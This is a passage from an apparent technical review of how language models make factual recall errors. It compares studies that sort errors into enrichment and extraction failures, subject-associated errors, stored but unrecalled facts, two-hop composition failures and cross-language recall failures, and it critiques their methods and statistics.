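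One of the extraction failures is a mistake in the answer key. For "Vladimir Nabokov was born in", the key gives Germany, but the model correctly answered "Russia", since Nabokov was born in Saint Petersburg. A few such mistakes wouldn't change the overall percentages much, but they would tend to inflate the number of extraction failures, because the model produces many relevant associations when it processes the subject, and the key's wrong answer may well be among them.

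The rule about capitalised tokens adds some uncertainty too. The model's actual top token might be "the" or "a", with the capitalised answer far behind, so some of the wrong answers are words that the model was unlikely to write. (It is also unclear which model made some of the errors. Three of the examples appear in both versions with the same wrong answers, but the March version attributes them to GPT-2 XL and the June version to Llama-2.)

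### The check by causal effect

In June, Yu and colleagues used patching to test the groups they had formed by projection. They measured the effects of MLP outputs at the last subject token and of attention outputs at the last prompt token. Most of the large effects came from lower-layer MLPs in enrichment failures and from upper-layer attention modules in extraction failures. Since the sorting rule didn't use causal effects, this result independently supports a difference between the groups, as the projection check did in March.

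However, the June version describes the experiment in two incompatible ways. In its list of steps, the experimenter puts a state from the wrong run into the noised run, as in the March version. In the explanation that follows, a state from the noised run instead replaces one in the wrong run, which should make the answer more factual. The first experiment tests whether a state is sufficient to bring the error back, while the second tests whether the error depends on that state. The second is closer to testing Yu and colleagues' claim that fixing the component would improve the answer.

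We can't tell from the June formula which experiment they ran. The formula defines the indirect effect as the log ratio after patching minus the log ratio in the original wrong run. With the invented numbers for Toulouse, this gives 5.3 − 8.0 = −2.7, whereas the March formula gives 5.3 − 2.3 = 3.0. Swapping the states in the other direction would also give a negative number if the patch reduced the error. But the plotted effects all start at zero and rise to at most about 1.5. The plots therefore fit the March formula, or the second experiment with its sign reversed, but not the June formula as written.

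The description of the noise has similar problems. The June version keeps noise samples that bring the log ratio below 1, and describes these as samples that make the model prefer the true object. But the model prefers the true object only when the log ratio is below 0. At 1, the wrong object is still 2.7 times as probable. The appendix repeats the March average of 2.3 after noise, which is impossible if every sample had to be below 1. It also gives the noise a standard deviation of 1, while the main text uses three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Some of this text was probably left over from March by accident, but a reader can't reconstruct the experiment without consulting the code.

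The versions also differ on the MLPs in the upper layers. In March, Yu and colleagues found that MLPs at the last prompt token contributed to errors, and they presented this as an addition to the usual account of recall, in which late MLPs contribute little. In June they attributed extraction failures to attention alone. The June results don't contradict the earlier finding, because the experiment patched MLPs only at the subject and so couldn't detect any contribution from late MLPs. Lu and colleagues and Niwa and colleagues both found that late MLPs help select correct answers, so these MLPs can presumably help select wrong ones too.

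### Association, robustness and uncertainty

Yu and colleagues recognised that their two groups might be an artefact of the internal measurements, so they also looked for differences that don't depend on either sorting rule. They measured the subject's association with the true object and with the wrong one as the inner product of their input embeddings. They measured robustness as the share of noise samples that fail to make the model prefer the true object, and uncertainty as the entropy of the model's prediction, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens.

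| Measure | Early-site (March) | Late-site (March) | Enrichment (June) | Extraction (June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with true object | 0.40 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association with wrong object | 0.85 | 2.03 | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Robustness | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Entropy | 4.39 | 4.17 | 4.54 | 4.76 |

The March figures are for Llama-2, and the June figures are averages over the three models.

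In both versions, the clearest difference between the groups is that subjects in extraction failures have stronger associations with both the true object and the wrong one, perhaps because these subjects are better known. Toulouse, for example, is strongly associated with Paris. Yu and colleagues conclude that in extraction failures the model can't overcome the subject's association with the wrong object, but the wrong object has the stronger association in enrichment failures too. In the March version, its association was about twice that of the true object in both groups. In the June version, the ratio was 1.7 for enrichment failures and 1.4 for extraction failures.

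Extraction failures were also less robust to noise than enrichment failures both times. In June, noise made the model prefer the true object in 55% of trials for extraction failures, but in only 14% for enrichment failures. Yu and colleagues suggest that in an extraction failure the model has already retrieved the right object and is one step away from choosing it, so a small disturbance is enough to correct the answer.

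The association results suggest another explanation. If the model answers "Paris" because of its strong link to "Toulouse", noise on the subject disrupts that link, and another city can easily overtake "Paris". If the model answers "January" because of the words "was formed in", noise on the subject leaves those words intact, and "January" stays ahead. The two groups would then differ in robustness to noise even if the model had never learned any of Toulouse's twin cities. To support the idea that the right object was close to being chosen, Yu and colleagues would need to show that noise favours the true object over other objects of the same kind.

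The results for uncertainty contradict each other. In March, early-site errors had the higher entropy, which fitted earlier findings that models are less certain when they lack knowledge. In June, enrichment failures had the lower entropy in the table, 4.54 against 4.76, but the text still describes the model as less certain about them. That description probably dates from March.

Differences between the models may also affect the June averages. GPT-J accounts for about half of all enrichment failures but only 16% of extraction failures. If Yu and colleagues pooled the errors instead of averaging each model separately, a difference between GPT-J and the other models could look like a difference between the kinds of error. In any case, the gap is small compared with the overall uncertainty, and the models were not confident about either kind of wrong answer. Even the lowest entropy in the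 table, 4.17, is equivalent to an even choice among 18 tokens if the unit is bits, or 65 if it is nats.

### How the two groups develop during training

In March, Yu and colleagues also examined when in training the two groups diverge. They used Pythia-1.4B, a 24-layer model whose developers saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the parameters at different stages of training). They sorted the final checkpoint's errors into early-site and late-site groups, then measured how strongly the modules favoured the true object at 32 of the checkpoints.

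For questions the final model answers correctly, the MLPs in the lower 12 layers gradually came to favour the true object over roughly the first half of training. The curve for late-site errors was very similar, but for early-site errors the projection onto the true object became negative. Attention in the upper 12 layers came to favour the true object strongly only for questions the final model answers correctly, and this began only after the lower MLPs had largely finished developing. Yu and colleagues place this transition at about the 70th pretraining step, but they must mean the 70th checkpoint, since it falls near the middle of training.

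Yu and colleagues conclude that the two stages of recall develop one after the other and that a failure to develop either one leads to errors. The similarity between late-site errors and correct answers is good evidence that the lower MLPs had learned something relevant to many of the questions the model gets wrong. The attention curves are weaker evidence for the conclusion, because Yu and colleagues grouped the questions by whether the final model answered them correctly. Whatever the reason for an error, a module close to the output is likely to end up favouring the true object less than it does for a correct answer.

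The negative values for early-site errors are also hard to interpret, because a token's projection is meaningful only relative to those of other tokens. If the model had never learned about a subject, the true object should score about the same as similar objects. A negative value would fit that explanation if the similar objects also scored below zero, but it could also mean that the MLPs had learned to favour something else.

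*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a different order of development, in which attention circuits for recalling facts about individuals form during a plateau in training, before recall starts to improve. Two experiments suggest this. In one, the researchers tested the role of attention by restarting training from scratch with attention patterns taken from saved checkpoints. In the other, they tracked how much attention the model pays to a person's name when it is about to give one of that person's attributes.

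The two findings may be compatible, because *How do language models learn facts?* measures where the heads attend, whereas Yu and colleagues measure which tokens the attention output favours. A head could learn early in training to attend from the end of the prompt to "Toulouse", but have nothing useful to copy until the MLPs have learned to add facts about the city. Its output would favour the right object only later, even though the head had hardly changed. If so, a weak projection from the upper attention modules could result from poor enrichment even if extraction had developed.

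## Do other ways of sorting errors find the same two failures?

Yu and colleagues sorted errors by whether the right object was prominent when the model processed the subject. Other researchers have sorted them by whether the wrong answer depends on the subject, whether the model can produce the fact in any context, or whether rewording the question corrects the answer. Each approach separates errors made with some relevant information from errors made with little or none, but estimates of how common each group is differ widely.

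### Errors that depend on the subject

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*, illustrate their distinction between associated and unassociated errors with Barack Obama, who was born in Honolulu. A model that gives his birthplace as Chicago makes an associated error, probably by using a real connection between Obama and that city. If it answers "Tokyo", the error is unassociated, since the model probably isn't using anything it learned about him.

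They tested two models on 12,293 prompts about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth, such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". They chose these relations because each has one answer that is easy to check and hard to guess. To sort the errors, they ran each prompt normally, then again with attention from the subject's tokens blocked. If the answer depended on the subject, the second run should give a very different output distribution.

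They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. For two distributions P and Q with the average M = (P + Q)/2, this is

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL(P‖M) is the sum over all tokens t of P(t) · log₂(P(t)/M(t)). The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no tokens in common. Suppose a model considers only two answers. If blocking the subject lowers the probability of "Chicago" from 80% to 20%, the JS divergence is about 0.28. If it lowers the probability from 50% to 40%, the divergence is only 0.007.

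Cheang and colleagues assumed that correct answers depend on the subject and used the average divergence of correct answers as the threshold. They counted errors with a higher divergence as associated.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B-v0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |
| Associated share of errors | 16.0% | 14.4% |

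This threshold is strict, because many correct answers must fall below their own average. If half of them do, and if errors that depend on the subject have a similar spread, the rule misses half of those errors. The true share for LLaMA-3-8B would then be about 32%.

### The same route as correct answers

When Cheang and colleagues intervened on correct answers, the effects were largest in early MLPs at the subject, in middle-layer attention from the subject to the last prompt token, and in late states at that token. Associated errors showed nearly the same pattern, but unassociated errors showed weaker effects. The attention result adds little, because the sorting rule already used the effect of blocking that attention.

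The subject's hidden states provide more independent evidence. In LLaMA-3-8B, their average length in associated errors was about 99% of that in correct answers. In unassociated errors, it was about 96% at the first layer and even lower in the middle layers. Cheang and colleagues conclude that training gave the model weaker representations of these subjects. The gap at the first layer probably comes from the names themselves, since the model has hardly begun to retrieve anything there.

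They also compared the states at the last prompt token across different prompts. In early layers, the average cosine similarity was about 0.9 for every group (1 means two vectors point in the same direction). By layer 25, it had dropped to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated errors, but only to 0.5 for unassociated errors. This difference also follows in part from the sorting rule, because if the subject has little effect on the output, prompts with the same template should produce similar states regardless of the subject.

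The groups differed clearly in how popular their subjects were. Among the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 94% of LLaMA-3-8B's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors. Among the most viewed subjects, associated errors rose to 14%. The model is therefore more likely to answer correctly about a well-known subject, but also more likely to give a wrong answer based on something it learned about that subject.

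### Detecting the errors and refusing to answer

Cheang and colleagues then tested whether a detector could distinguish each kind of error from correct answers. They trained probes on three internal signals, using 1,000 errors and 1,000 correct answers, and tested them on 200 of each. They also tried the probability of the answer and the subject's popularity, which need no access to hidden states. They scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen error a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

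| Signal (LLaMA-3-8B) | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last subject token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the last prompt token to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the last prompt token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Checking whether five sampled answers agreed gave a similar contrast, 0.62 against 0.84. Associated errors tend to repeat across samples, as correct answers do.

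The evidence supports a weaker claim than Cheang and colleagues' conclusion that hidden states encode whether the model is recalling something and not whether the answer is true. An AUROC of 0.69 is too low for a useful detector, but its 95% confidence interval (0.66 to 0.72) is well above chance, so the last hidden state carries some information about correctness. The sorting rule also makes detection harder, because it selects errors that depend on the subject at least as much as the average correct answer does.

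Refusal tuning, which trains a model to decline questions it would get wrong, had the same weakness. After training on unassociated errors, LLaMA-3-8B refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated errors, but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. It evidently had not learned to distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When trained on associated errors instead, it still refused only 33% of new questions that had led to such errors.

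### Sorting facts by behaviour alone

Calderon and colleagues could test closed models such as GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro because their method does not use hidden states. Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

A fact counts as encoded, or stored, if the model can complete the source passage or answer a question placed after the passage. The four questions that test whether the model knows the fact omit the passage, and the model answers them both with and without "thinking" (writing out intermediate reasoning). Calderon and colleagues never allow thinking in the encoding tests, because the model might then deduce a fact it hadn't stored.

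| Share of facts (%) | Gemma3-4B | Gemma3-27B | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and recalled directly | 10.4 | 36.2 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
| Encoded but recalled only with thinking | 3.6 | 8.6 | 21.5 | 14.9 |
| Encoded but not recalled | 28.9 | 31.6 | 12.2 | 10.9 |
| Not encoded but answered with thinking | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Neither encoded nor known | 56.7 | 23.1 | 4.0 | 1.6 |

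The larger Gemma model encodes far more facts than the smaller one, but it also has slightly more encoded facts that it can't recall. When Calderon and colleagues raised the pass mark from 50% to 99% of the answers, most of the frontier models' failures still involved encoded facts.

Rare facts account for many of the recall failures. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from the most viewed fifth of pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the most viewed pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least viewed. An error about an obscure subject is therefore weak evidence that a frontier model never learned the fact. It is stronger evidence for small models, which have a much wider encoding gap between popular and rare facts.

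Reversed questions are also harder. A model may know where Oasis played their first gig but fail to say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked for the object and 74% when asked for the subject. With multiple-choice questions, reversing the question made little difference or helped, and Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the link in both directions. However, the reversed multiple-choice question lists "Oasis" among its options, so the model could start from the band and retrieve the club, which is the direction it learned. Without the options, enrichment has to start from "Boardwalk", and a link stored under "Oasis" may never become active.

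When models trained to use thinking did so, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, and at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Their correct answers also became more consistent across the eight attempts, so thinking did more than produce a wider range of guesses. Calderon and colleagues argue that thinking mainly helps the model find the stored fact, since none of the questions requires several steps. It could also help the model narrow down the options, for example by recalling that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a club there.

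If a model recovers a fact by thinking, that doesn't show which stage failed before, because thinking gives the model more chances both to enrich a subject, with each name it writes, and to extract an attribute, at each new position. A recall failure, as Calderon and colleagues use the term, can be an enrichment failure or an extraction failure.

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found a similar gap between having facts and using them. Models answered questions about scientists by choosing between two candidates, and separate questions tested whether they knew the fact that ruled out one candidate and the fact that fitted the other. In 60.66% of one Claude configuration's wrong choices, the model answered both separate questions correctly. Complete ignorance of the two facts explained at most 5.5% of errors. Some of the remaining errors may be failures to compare two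 facts that the model recalled correctly.

### Rewording and resampling

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) try to correct each error by changing the question's wording, the instructions or the way the model samples its answer. If any variant produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. They call it a confabulation if no variant produces the right answer or leads the model to admit uncertainty. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and other short factual questions.

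With about ten paraphrases per question, 62% of errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were admitted uncertainty. When the variants included an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and admitted uncertainty rose to 32%. So for most of the errors that no rewording corrected, the model sometimes answered "I don't know" when given this instruction.

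Kim and colleagues point out that these labels depend on how many prompts the researcher tries. Further prompts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion, but never the reverse. The labels mostly stopped changing at around ten paraphrases, but even a large number of paraphrases can miss a stored fact. Sok and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which models ranked the right answer first but failed to produce it even after extensive sampling.

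More attempts also mean more lucky guesses. If each of ten paraphrases independently had a 5% chance of producing the right answer by luck, about 40% of errors on facts the model never learned would count as semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases didn't hint at the right answer, but this doesn't rule out luck. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of paraphrases and Llama on 13%, so luck could account for some of them.

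Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording on overall scores in 104 comparisons. That doesn't necessarily contradict these results, because two wordings can have the same score while the model gets different facts right with each.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) compares a model's repeated answers to the same question. An error is "stubborn" if the model keeps giving the same wrong fact and "transient" if the answer varies from sample to sample. These categories resemble associated and unassociated errors, judging by how consistent the answers were in Cheang and colleagues' test. They don't match the division by rewording, since a model could repeat an error every time under one wording and answer correctly under another.

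### Are "encoded", "enriched" and "associated" the same property?

Encoding is a property of the model's parameters, while enrichment and association describe a single run. A fact can be encoded without being enriched. An answer is associated with the subject if it depends on the subject, even if the fact is not encoded and the right object never becomes prominent at the subject.

Invented answers to the Space Needle prompt show how enrichment and association can come apart:

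| | The answer depends on the subject | The answer doesn't depend on the subject |
|---|---|---|
| "Seattle" is prominent at the subject | "Washington", another item that the model retrieved about the tower | "Chicago", because later layers made no use of what the model had retrieved |
| "Seattle" isn't prominent at the subject | "Houston", because "Space" suggests NASA | "Chicago", because it often follows "downtown" |

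The top row contains extraction failures and the bottom row enrichment failures, as Yu and colleagues define them. Cheang and colleagues separate the left column from the right. Both divisions separate "Washington" from the second "Chicago", which may be why they look like the same distinction, but they group the other two answers differently.

The word "associated" has a broader meaning in other work. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, define the association between some words s in a prompt and some words o in the output as

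Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o in output | s in prompt) / P(o in output) ]

Sun and colleagues argue that a model errs when the wrong answer is more strongly associated with the prompt than the right one. If "Elton John" appears in 1% of a model's answers overall, but in 20% when the prompt mentions *The Lion King*, for which he wrote songs, the association is log 20, or about 3.0. They distinguish errors in which a wrong association dominates from errors in which the two associations are about equal, often because neither is strong. The second kind is typical of rare facts.

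To find the words responsible for an error, they replaced parts of the prompt at random and looked for the words that most reliably brought the error back. When they kept half of a prompt's tokens, chosen this way, and replaced the rest, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model repeated the error 46.5% of the time, compared with 19.8% for tokens chosen by the best competing method. For OLMo-7B, whose training data is public, the repetition rates correlated at 0.72 with how often the prompt words and the wrong answer occurred together in training documents.

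The words responsible for an error can come from anywhere in the prompt. When a model continues "Mountain City Four was formed in" with "December", the error probably comes from a strong association with "was formed in". Sun and colleagues would then class it as an error with a dominant wrong association. Cheang and colleagues would call it unassociated, because the answer doesn't depend on the subject, and Yu and colleagues classed it as an enrichment failure.

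Errors can also arise at a later point than any of these divisions cover. In a paper from March 2026, Sok and colleagues studied errors in which the first token of the right answer is readable at an intermediate layer but gets too little support at the end, so the model predicts another token. If the right answer is readable at the last prompt token, extraction has at least partly succeeded. Yu and colleagues' rule can't detect this, because it is applied only to the subject.

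### Why the shares differ so much

Each approach has a group of errors in which the model seems to have had relevant information, but the size of that group varies enormously:

| Reason for placing an error in the group | Model | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| The right object ranks in the top 1% at the subject | Llama-2-7B-chat | 77.9% |
| | GPT-J | 32.7% |
| The answer depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does | LLaMA-3-8B | 16.0% |
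| | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 14.4% |
| The model can produce the fact when given its source passage | Gemma3-12B | 53% |
| | GPT-5 | 88% |
| Some variant of the prompt gives the right answer | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B | 62% |

(The figures for Gemma3-12B and GPT-5 follow from Calderon and colleagues' results without thinking, and count facts instead of individual wrong answers.)

The gap between 77.9% and 16.0% comes partly from how the groups are defined. The top-1% rule probably lets in some errors by chance, which makes its group too large, while the strict divergence threshold probably makes its group too small.

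The prompts have an effect in the same direction. Many ParaRel questions have a country, city or language as the answer, and such words can rank highly for almost any subject of the right type. Cheang and colleagues asked about the relatives and birth dates of often obscure people, so their models had little to retrieve and few ways to guess. A dataset with more famous people would have raised their share of associated errors. Their templates also put the relation before the subject, so the state at the subject can already reflect the question, unlike in ParaRel prompts that begin with the subject.

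The choice of model also matters, but how much depends on the sorting rule. Yu and colleagues found that the share of extraction failures differed by 45 percentage points between GPT-J and Llama-2, while the two models that Cheang and colleagues tested differed by less than two points. Llama-2-7B-chat had also been trained to follow instructions, unlike LLaMA-3-8B.

Applying both rules to one model's errors on one set of prompts would remove the last two explanations. If the shares stayed at 77.9% and 16.0%, at least 62% of all errors would be extraction failures that don't depend on the subject, like the first "Chicago" in the table of invented answers. Researchers could test whether this group is real by adjusting both thresholds so that the same share of correct answers passes each, then rewording the remaining questions and adding the source passages. If the model often gave the right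 answer, it had probably stored the facts and failed to use them. If it rarely did, and other objects of the same kind ranked as highly as the right one, the projection had probably detected little more than the type of answer.

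## Where do two-step and cross-language questions fail?

A model can recall two facts separately and still fail to combine them. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", it has to combine (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) with (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). Lennon is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second, which makes him the bridge entity of this two-hop question. The prompt doesn't name him, so the model can't start enriching his representation at the first layer. It has to identify the performer of "Imagine" before it can retrieve his spouse.

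The first step of a two-step question can finish too late for the second, because a transformer runs its layers once, in order. Suppose that the MLPs linking Lennon to Yoko Ono are in layers 5 to 12, but the model doesn't identify Lennon until layer 15. By then those MLPs have already run, and the later layers may not hold the link. The same model would complete "The spouse of John Lennon is" correctly, because the name reaches those MLPs in time.

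Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this explanation on six Llama and Pythia models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata and dropped those that a model still answered correctly after "Imagine" or "the performer of" was removed, since it could have been guessing or associating the song directly with Ono. They then studied 202 to 595 errors per model, all on questions for which the model answered both single facts correctly. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, also exclude questions whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training.

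### Does the bridge appear too late?

Biran and colleagues looked for the bridge with Patchscopes, a method that has the model describe a hidden state in words. The states at "Imagine" produced the bridge in 41–78% of cases, depending on the model and whether it answered correctly. On average, the bridge first appeared between layers 5 and 12 in the models with 32 to 40 layers, and at layers 27 to 29 in the 80-layer Llama 3 70B. When the models answered correctly, the final answer first appeared at the last prompt token a few layers later, around layers 13 to 17 in the smaller models.

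This order fits the explanation, but the comparison between right and wrong answers supports it only weakly. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later when the answer was wrong than when it was right, and in the other two it appeared slightly earlier. Patchscopes could also make the bridge seem to appear earlier than it does, since the model may identify Lennon only while describing the state.

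Biran and colleagues also used attention knockout, projection and Patchscopes together to find the earliest layer showing that information had moved from "Imagine" to the last prompt token. In five of the six models, this layer was earlier for errors than for correct answers (7.5 against 10.2 in Llama 3 8B). In errors, the last token might therefore collect information before the model has resolved the bridge entity. However, the knockout test counted any change in the generated text for errors, whereas for correct answers it counted only changes that made the model lose the answer. The looser test for errors would tend to give earlier layers.

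### Feeding later states back

Back-patching tests the explanation more directly. The experimenter saves a hidden state from a later layer, runs the prompt again and inserts the saved state at the same token in an earlier layer. The early layers then process a state that may already encode Lennon. Biran and colleagues counted an error as corrected if patching between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

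| Model | Errors corrected at the source entity ("Imagine") | Errors corrected at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

This intervention is evidence that the models could often reach the right answer without new parameters. It is less certain how many of the corrections come from running later states through the early layers again. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a later and an earlier layer, and an error counts as corrected if any pair produces the right answer. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of doing so by luck, about 39% of errors would count as corrected. Inserting states from unrelated prompts would have been a useful control. Back-patching preserved 100% of the correct answers because, under the same rule,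 a single harmless pair is enough.

*When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (Serval, 2026) tested back-patching against a control on weekday questions in SmolLM3-3B. The model correctly answered 96% of one-step questions but only 36% of two-step ones (guessing would give 14%). Back-patching did only slightly better than the control, and the best pair of layers was unstable. Counting weekdays may differ from recalling two facts about people, so the result doesn't refute Biran and colleagues, but it suggests that the any-pair figures are too optimistic.

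### When the bridge beats the answer

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) used a harder wording, "Mozart's mother's spouse is". The relations follow the name, so the model cannot identify the bridge (Maria) until it reaches "mother". Across 568 such questions about people, Llama-2-7B favoured the right answer in 52.3% and the bridge in 42.4%. In the remaining 5.3%, it skipped the first relation, which in this example would mean favouring Mozart's own wife.

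A projection-based method traced the errors by scoring each neuron on how much it raised the probability of the model's prediction. The upper layers at the word "mother" had more influence when the model answered "Maria" than when it answered "Leopold". This is partly expected, because those layers hold the answer to "Mozart's mother is" and the method traces whatever the model predicts. Activation patching showed a similar difference, so both methods support this result.

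In their account, information about Maria reaches the last token around layer 28, and the few remaining layers use it to raise the score of "Leopold", but it raises the score of "Maria" even more. They consider this only partly consistent with the bridge arriving too late, because the late layers hold some of the second fact.

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou propose back attention as a remedy. The model first processes the prompt once. A new attention module then lets an early layer attend to states that higher layers produced at any position. The module adds its output to the early layer's input, and the model runs again from there. They added the module at layer 6 and trained it on each task. On two-hop questions, accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 6.5% to 37.0% in Llama 3.2 3B and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B.

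The baseline models had no task training, so some of these gains may come from the training itself. An arithmetic experiment is better controlled, because all the models trained on the same sums. A one-layer transformer scored 83.8%, a two-layer transformer scored 92.5%, and a one-layer transformer with back attention scored 93.8%.

### Are more layers enough?

Results from looped models, which run the same layers several times, suggest that a second pass only partly solves the problem. *DiscoLoop* (2026) describes one such model, trained from scratch on invented facts. Looping allowed it to answer new two-hop questions, but its accuracy remained far from perfect. Adjusting the hidden states at the bridge's position, with no further training, nearly closed the gap on the hardest questions. The model had made those errors despite the second pass because it represented the bridge in a form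 it couldn't use well.

*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) tested two pretrained looped models, Ouro-1.4B and Ouro-2.6B, on questions whose facts were all given in the prompt. In the first loop, the models answered nearly every one-hop question correctly but failed 42% (1.4B) and 35% (2.6B) of the two-hop questions. Moving attention queries, which determine what information a token attends to, from a later loop to an earlier one recovered much more performance than moving keys and values. The first loop therefore seems to fail mainly because it computes the wrong query at the answer position.

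Recent frontier models are much better at two-hop recall, though still unreliable. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs Can Do 2-Hop and 3-Hop Latent No-CoT Reasoning*, asked questions such as who won the literature Nobel in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% correctly, Claude Opus 4 31% and GPT-4 9.7%. Part of this came from filler: when the prompt continued with the numbers from 1 to 300, Gemini improved from 46% to 60% and Opus from 17% to 31%. Filler gives a model more token positions but no more layers, because any path from the question to the answer still passes through each layer at most once. For the questions that filler corrected, the models must therefore have had enough layers. (Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off, so there is a small chance that some of its answers used hidden reasoning.)

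In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) question whether recall has to proceed hop by hop. They applied Patchscopes to questions with two to four hops in GPT-J and Llama-3-8B. With two hops, they found the same order as Biran and colleagues. With four hops in Llama, the final answer appeared at the last prompt token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge appeared at the subject (layer 5.6). Such an early answer may be a guess based on the wording of the question. Liu and colleagues call it an intuition-like signal, and their patching experiments suggest that GPT-J relies more than Llama on these early states at the end of the prompt.

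When a model knows each single fact but still gets the combined question wrong, they attribute the error to insufficient recall or insufficient extraction. This seems right for two-hop errors in general. If the model identifies Lennon only after the layers that would have added "Yoko Ono", it fails to enrich the bridge because of timing. If "Leopold" gains support but loses to "Maria", extraction has failed.

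But the rule that Yu, Cao and colleagues used to sort single-fact errors can't distinguish these cases, because it checks for the right object at the subject named in the prompt. "Yoko Ono" might rank highly at "Imagine" through association with the song, even if the model never used Lennon as a bridge. A version for two-hop questions would have to check for the answer wherever the bridge appears.

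### Recall in other languages

Questions in another language also require an extra step, since the model may have learned the fact mostly from English text. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) studied correct answers in English and ten other languages. They used two left-to-right models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), along with mT5 (3.7 billion), which has a separate encoder for the input.

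Causal tracing found the familiar early MLP site at the last subject token in EuroLLM and mT5, but not in XGLM. In all three models, both late MLPs and late attention mattered. Projection gave a similar result for the two left-to-right models, EuroLLM and XGLM, where MLPs often promoted the answer before any attention module did, although attention still dominated in English.

To find out when a model determines the output language, Fierro and colleagues took the state at the last token of an English prompt and inserted it into a prompt in another language. For example, the English prompt might ask for France's capital and the Spanish one for the United Kingdom's. If the patched model answers "London" instead of "Londres", the inserted state encoded the request for a capital and the use of English, but not yet the answer. The patched model often gave such answers when the state came from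 just before the layers where projection showed the answer emerging.

In another experiment, the two prompts asked for different attributes of the same subject. XGLM and EuroLLM often gave the attribute requested in the English prompt, but in the other prompt's language, such as "París" in Spanish. The relation therefore reaches the last token before the language does. In mT5, both arrive at about the same time. Fierro and colleagues conclude that models represent subjects largely independently of language, while extraction depends on the language. Because they kept only correct answers and dropped languages with too few of them, their results describe the languages where recall works best.

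### Failing to recall and failing to translate

*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) examined the errors by testing Llama-3.2-3B on 477 facts in each of six languages: English, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. The model answered only 21.3% of the non-English prompts correctly. When it did answer correctly, the logit lens typically ranked the English answer first around layer 21, and the answer in the prompt's language overtook it in the last layers.

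They sorted the errors by whether the correct English answer ranked first at layer 21. It did in 21.7% of them, which they describe as translation failures. They describe the other 78.3% as failures to engage the model's English recall mechanism.

The split is based on projection alone and depends heavily on the layer. By the paper's counts, the share of translation failures would be 12% if measured at layer 20 and 51% at layer 26. The matching is also lenient, because a token counts as correct if it appears anywhere within the English answer. For 24% of the questions answered correctly, the English answer didn't rank first at layer 21, so the model may not always go through English.

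Even in English, the model answered only 61.3% of the test prompts correctly, so some "recall failures" probably involve facts it can't recall in any language. Other errors may come from how the prompts are worded. The sample Japanese and Korean prompts for classifying animals are already complete sentences ("The elephant is classified biologically"), so "mammal" doesn't naturally follow.

The interventions provide stronger evidence. For translation, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues subtracted the average state on factual prompts from the average state on prompts asking for a translation, and added the difference at layer 21. For recall, they averaged the last-token states over prompts with five worked examples and added the result at layer 3. When they combined the two interventions, they added the translation vector at layer 25 instead.

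| Accuracy on test prompts (%) | Original | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.4 | 24.7 | 36.3 | 41.8 |
| Japanese | 6.5 | 19.5 | 31.5 | 33.9 |
| Korean | 10.5 | 24.2 | 29.0 | 29.0 |
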